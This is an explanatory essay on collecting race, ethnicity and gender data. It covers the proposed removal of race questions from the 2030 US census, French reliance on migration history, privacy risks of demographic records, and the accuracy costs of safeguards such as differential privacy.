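Statisticians could keep using old census counts, but these soon go out of date. A group that grows by 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years. Dividing its current deaths by its old population would overstate its death rate by 22%, an error about as large as the gap in heart disease.

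### The end of federal questions on gender identity

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to recognise only two sexes, male and female. The order required agencies to offer only those two answers on forms that record a person's sex, and not to ask about gender identity. The Federation of American Scientists says this will almost completely eliminate gender identity from future federal data collection.

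The order settled the dispute over whether federal forms should record sex, gender identity or both. Analysts can still use federal data to compare females with males, but new data will seldom let them compare transgender people with anyone else. Federal surveys will mostly be unable to show whether transgender Americans' access to health care changes over the next few years.

### The proposal for the 2030 census

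Every American census since 1790 has asked about race in some form. On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed barring questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form. The proposal would also bar questions on sexual orientation and exclude most noncitizens without a green card from the count that determines each state's seats in Congress.

The bureau mainly argues that the Constitution gives the census only one purpose, to divide seats among the states, and that the count "should be colorblind". It also says that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort the count, and that the change would promote efficiency. *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the administration also says such questions threaten privacy and that removing them would improve response rates.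 The Georgetown Center for Children and Families adds that the bureau cited legal developments, including *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to challenge voting maps as discriminatory.

The constitutional argument is right that dividing seats among states requires only each state's total, but it does not show that asking about race makes those totals less accurate. A shorter form might persuade more people to respond. However, the bureau's 2026 field test cannot show what happens when the race and ethnicity questions are left out because, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), it used the same ones as the 2020 census.

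The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026), which represent demographers and research centres, reply that the census form is already extremely short and that the bureau has not required people to answer every question. Removing the race questions might therefore save respondents little effort.

The bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey, but that survey reaches only a sample of households. Its estimates for a small group in one neighbourhood can be too imprecise to use, and analysts need census totals to weight the sample correctly. This matters to organisations such as MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil-rights group that relies on census data in voting-rights lawsuits.

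The government could also take people's race from existing records. In *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026), civil-rights advocates object that this would give officials more power to decide what race people are. The Census Bureau already combines records to assign race when it works with administrative data, but it has not said whether it would do so for the 2030 census. If it did, it would still classify people by race but would no longer ask them. The records could be old, and some might contain someone else's judgement of a person's race.

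Nearly 150,000 people and organisations had commented by the 2 November deadline, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Most opposed the rule, including 153 House Democrats, while 45 House Republicans supported it. An analysis of 52,424 earlier comments, which Contreras cites, found that 86% opposed it. People who comment on federal rules are not a random sample, so these figures are weak evidence of public opinion.

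In mid-November the rule was still a proposal. The administration is due to report the topics of the census questions to Congress by 1 April 2027, and Congress makes the final decision. Lawsuits are likely, and Michigan Public notes that a new administration could reverse the plans after taking office in 2029.

### What French researchers use in place of race

France restricts ethnic statistics more than the United States does, but its researchers still study ethnic inequality. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on race or ethnic origin. The census asks about birthplace and nationality but not race, and in 2025 it added an optional question on where people's parents were born.

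French researchers often use migration history instead of race. The survey *Trajectories and Origins*, run by the national statistics office, Insee, and the demographic institute INED, interviewed about 27,000 people in 2019 and 2020. It asked where they, their parents and their grandparents were born. Researchers can use the answers to compare, for example, the children of Algerian immigrants with people whose parents were both born in France. Researchers also need people's nationality at birth, because many people born in colonial Algeria were the children of European settlers.

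Birthplace can reveal some disparities quickly. Insee compared deaths in March and April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, with deaths in the same months of 2019:

increase = deaths in 2020 ÷ deaths in 2019 − 1

Deaths rose by 22% among people born in France and by 114% among people born in African countries outside the Maghreb (Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia). Comparing each group with itself a year earlier avoids the denominator problem. This works for a sudden change like an epidemic, but it cannot show whether a group's death rate was already higher in 2019.

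Migration history becomes less useful for detecting racial discrimination with each generation. A Black woman whose parents and grandparents were all born in Paris has the same recorded history as most White Parisians. If employers reject her because she is Black, data on birthplace will put her in the group they are presumed to favour. Such data also make it hard to separate the effect of having immigrant parents from the effect of looking Black or Arab. The best test would be to study people who look Black or Arab but have no recent migration history, and the data don't identify them.

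Some French surveys approximate ascribed race by asking people how others see them. In 2016 the Defender of Rights, an official body that deals with discrimination, surveyed more than 5,000 people about police identity checks. Among young men who said that others saw them as Black or Arab, 80% had been stopped in the previous five years, compared with 16% of everyone else. Part of this gap reflects age and sex, because the comparison group includes women and older men, but the question at least matches what a police officer might react to.

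France does collect categories, but different ones, and mostly in samples. The main loss is detail. A survey of 27,000 people can describe the country, but it cannot show how one town's hospital treats its Black patients.

### The case against collecting

One argument against collecting the categories is that others could misuse the data. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that a record of someone's race or sexuality can be used to discriminate against them in hiring, advertising or prices, which is difficult to prove in an individual case. Governments also increasingly request data from companies. If a company adds a field for a fairness audit, officials could use it to help choose whom to detain or deport.

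Removing names from the data can protect individuals from exposure, but officials can still misuse the data to find a group. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the US army counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which helped the army round them up for internment. The bureau's director apologised in 2000.

People who disclose information about themselves can also reveal it about others. If many users who behave in a certain way say they are gay, a company can guess that a user who behaves the same way but never answered is gay too. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore consider individual consent too weak a protection, especially when people agree only because they need the service.

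Organisations that collect demographic data may later use it for something else. In 2019 the American government introduced PATTERN, a tool for assessing prisoners' risk of reoffending and choosing suitable programmes for them. Its developers had trained it on demographic data and criminal histories. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had collected the data for that purpose.

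When people fear such uses, they may withhold answers or give false ones. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms. An organisation that has lost people's trust can therefore collect more data but measure disparities less accurately. Suppose landlords have mistreated 300 of the 1,000 members of a group. If half of those 300 leave the race question blank, and so do 10% of the other 700, the records will show 150 mistreated people out of 780, or 19%, instead of 30%. If the rate for another group is 15%, the measured gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 4.

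Andrus and Villeneuve's most distinctive objection is that fairness can become a reason for surveillance. Governments and companies have often subjected disadvantaged communities to intrusive data collection in the name of better services, and fairness audits give them another reason to do so. The company that holds the data also largely decides what counts as fair. Insurers, for instance, promoted "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, which helped them justify charging some groups more. An audit can also distract from more basic questions, such as whether the police should use a system at all.

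These are serious risks, but Andrus and Villeneuve do not estimate how often they lead to harm. Some of their examples would have happened even if no one had been asked about race or gender. For instance, immigration officers bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, and the company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media.

Inferring people's categories is also more useful for targeting a group than for measuring a disparity. An official looking for undocumented immigrants can start with a list on which half the names are wrong and check them one by one. A researcher using the same list would badly misjudge the gap between these immigrants and other people. A ban on asking people their category can therefore hinder researchers more than officials.

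### What the safeguards cost

Andrus and Villeneuve examine several ways to reduce the risks of collecting demographic data, and do not argue that organisations should never collect it. Most of these methods make the results less accurate. The last row of the table gives a simpler option.

| Safeguard | How it protects people | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Merging answers until nobody has a unique combination (k-anonymity) | Makes it harder to find a person by matching details | Hides differences within the merged groups |
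| Changing some answers at random | Leaves doubt about any one person's true answer | Shrinks gaps, and correcting them requires a larger sample |
| Adding noise to published results (differential privacy) | Hides whether any one person is in the data | Distorts small counts most |
| Calculating with encrypted data | Lets organisations produce totals without seeing individual answers | Adds no error, but makes wrong records harder to find |
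| Giving control to a data trust or cooperative | Lets a trustee or the members decide who uses the data | Covers only people who volunteer |
| Asking only a random sample | Leaves most people out of the data | Gives imprecise results for small groups |

Randomly changing people's answers makes disparities harder to measure, and how much harder depends heavily on a group's size. Suppose a computer switches a quarter of all answers between "member" and "not a member". If the two groups are equal in size, 75% of people recorded as members are members (the PPV), and 75% of people recorded as non-members are non-members (the NPV). A 10-point gap between the groups then appears as 5 points. An analyst who knows the switching rate can correct this by doubling the result, but that also doubles the standard error, so the analyst needs four times as many people for the same precision.

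If a group makes up 1% of the population, only about 3% of the people recorded as members belong to it. The 10-point gap then appears as about 0.26 points. The analyst can still correct for this, but would need about 77 times as many people as without the safeguard. The people who most need protection are often in small groups, where the safeguard reduces accuracy the most.

Noise in published tables has a similar effect. Adding 10 people to a count of 50 changes it by 20%, while adding 10 to a count of 50,000 changes it by 0.02%. But publishing without enough protection can let people be identified. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Census Bureau swapped the records of similar households near each other to protect privacy. It later found in its own tests that someone could identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 data, about one in six, by linking the records to commercial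 databases. The bureau therefore used differential privacy in 2020, though not for the state totals that determine seats in Congress, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families explains.

The Commerce Department's 2026 restrictions ban both methods. Schneider contrasts the ban with the administration's claim that it wants to drop the race questions to protect people's privacy. Dropping the questions would leave no answers to expose, but the government had just banned a way to protect the answers while keeping the questions.

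Technical safeguards also leave the organisation in charge of the categories. Andrus and Villeneuve prefer to combine these safeguards with trusts and cooperatives, through which people could decide what to collect and how to define fairness. This control sometimes makes the data more valid. Indigenous tribes that ran their own data collection have rejected "blood quantum", an external rule that defines membership by a person's share of Indigenous ancestry, and used their own definitions. Andrus and Villeneuve admit that such bodies are unlikely to form unless laws or public pressure force companies to deal with them. They also warn that poorer people may feel more pressure to sell their data.

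### When collecting less would serve a group better

Whether a group is better off without the data depends on what people would do with it:

expected benefit = chance that someone acts on the findings × people helped × benefit to each

expected harm = chance of misuse × people exposed × harm to each

Suppose a bank records the race of 1,000 customers from one group. There is a 20% chance that the bank will change a rule because of the data, which would get loans for 50 of them. There is also a 1% chance that someone will misuse the data against all 1,000. On average, ten people gain a loan and ten suffer from misuse. Collecting the data is worthwhile if misuse means unwanted advertising, but not if it means deportation. The chance of misuse is the hardest number to estimate, because the data may outlast the people who collected it and the laws that protect it.

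Collecting less is better for a group only if the expected harm from collecting the data is larger than the expected benefit, and if that harm depends on the record. Leaving out the question would protect people very little if officials could identify them from their names or existing files. There must also be no safer way to learn most of the same things, such as a small anonymous survey or an experiment with invented applicants, because the group would do better with that than with no data.

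The proposal for the 2030 census does not seem to meet these conditions. Health researchers, courts and local governments use the counts, so the expected benefit of collecting them is large, and a sample cannot fully replace them. Even without the questions, the government could still assign people a race from its own records. The case for dropping the questions would be stronger if the bureau had shown that they keep many people from responding, or if it had no other way to protect the answers.

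In a country that prosecutes people for being transgender, a clinic's list of transgender patients could be used to imprison them, so patients would have good reason to answer falsely about their gender. The government is also unlikely to act on evidence that their health is poor. The clinic could instead learn what to improve by interviewing a few patients without recording their names.
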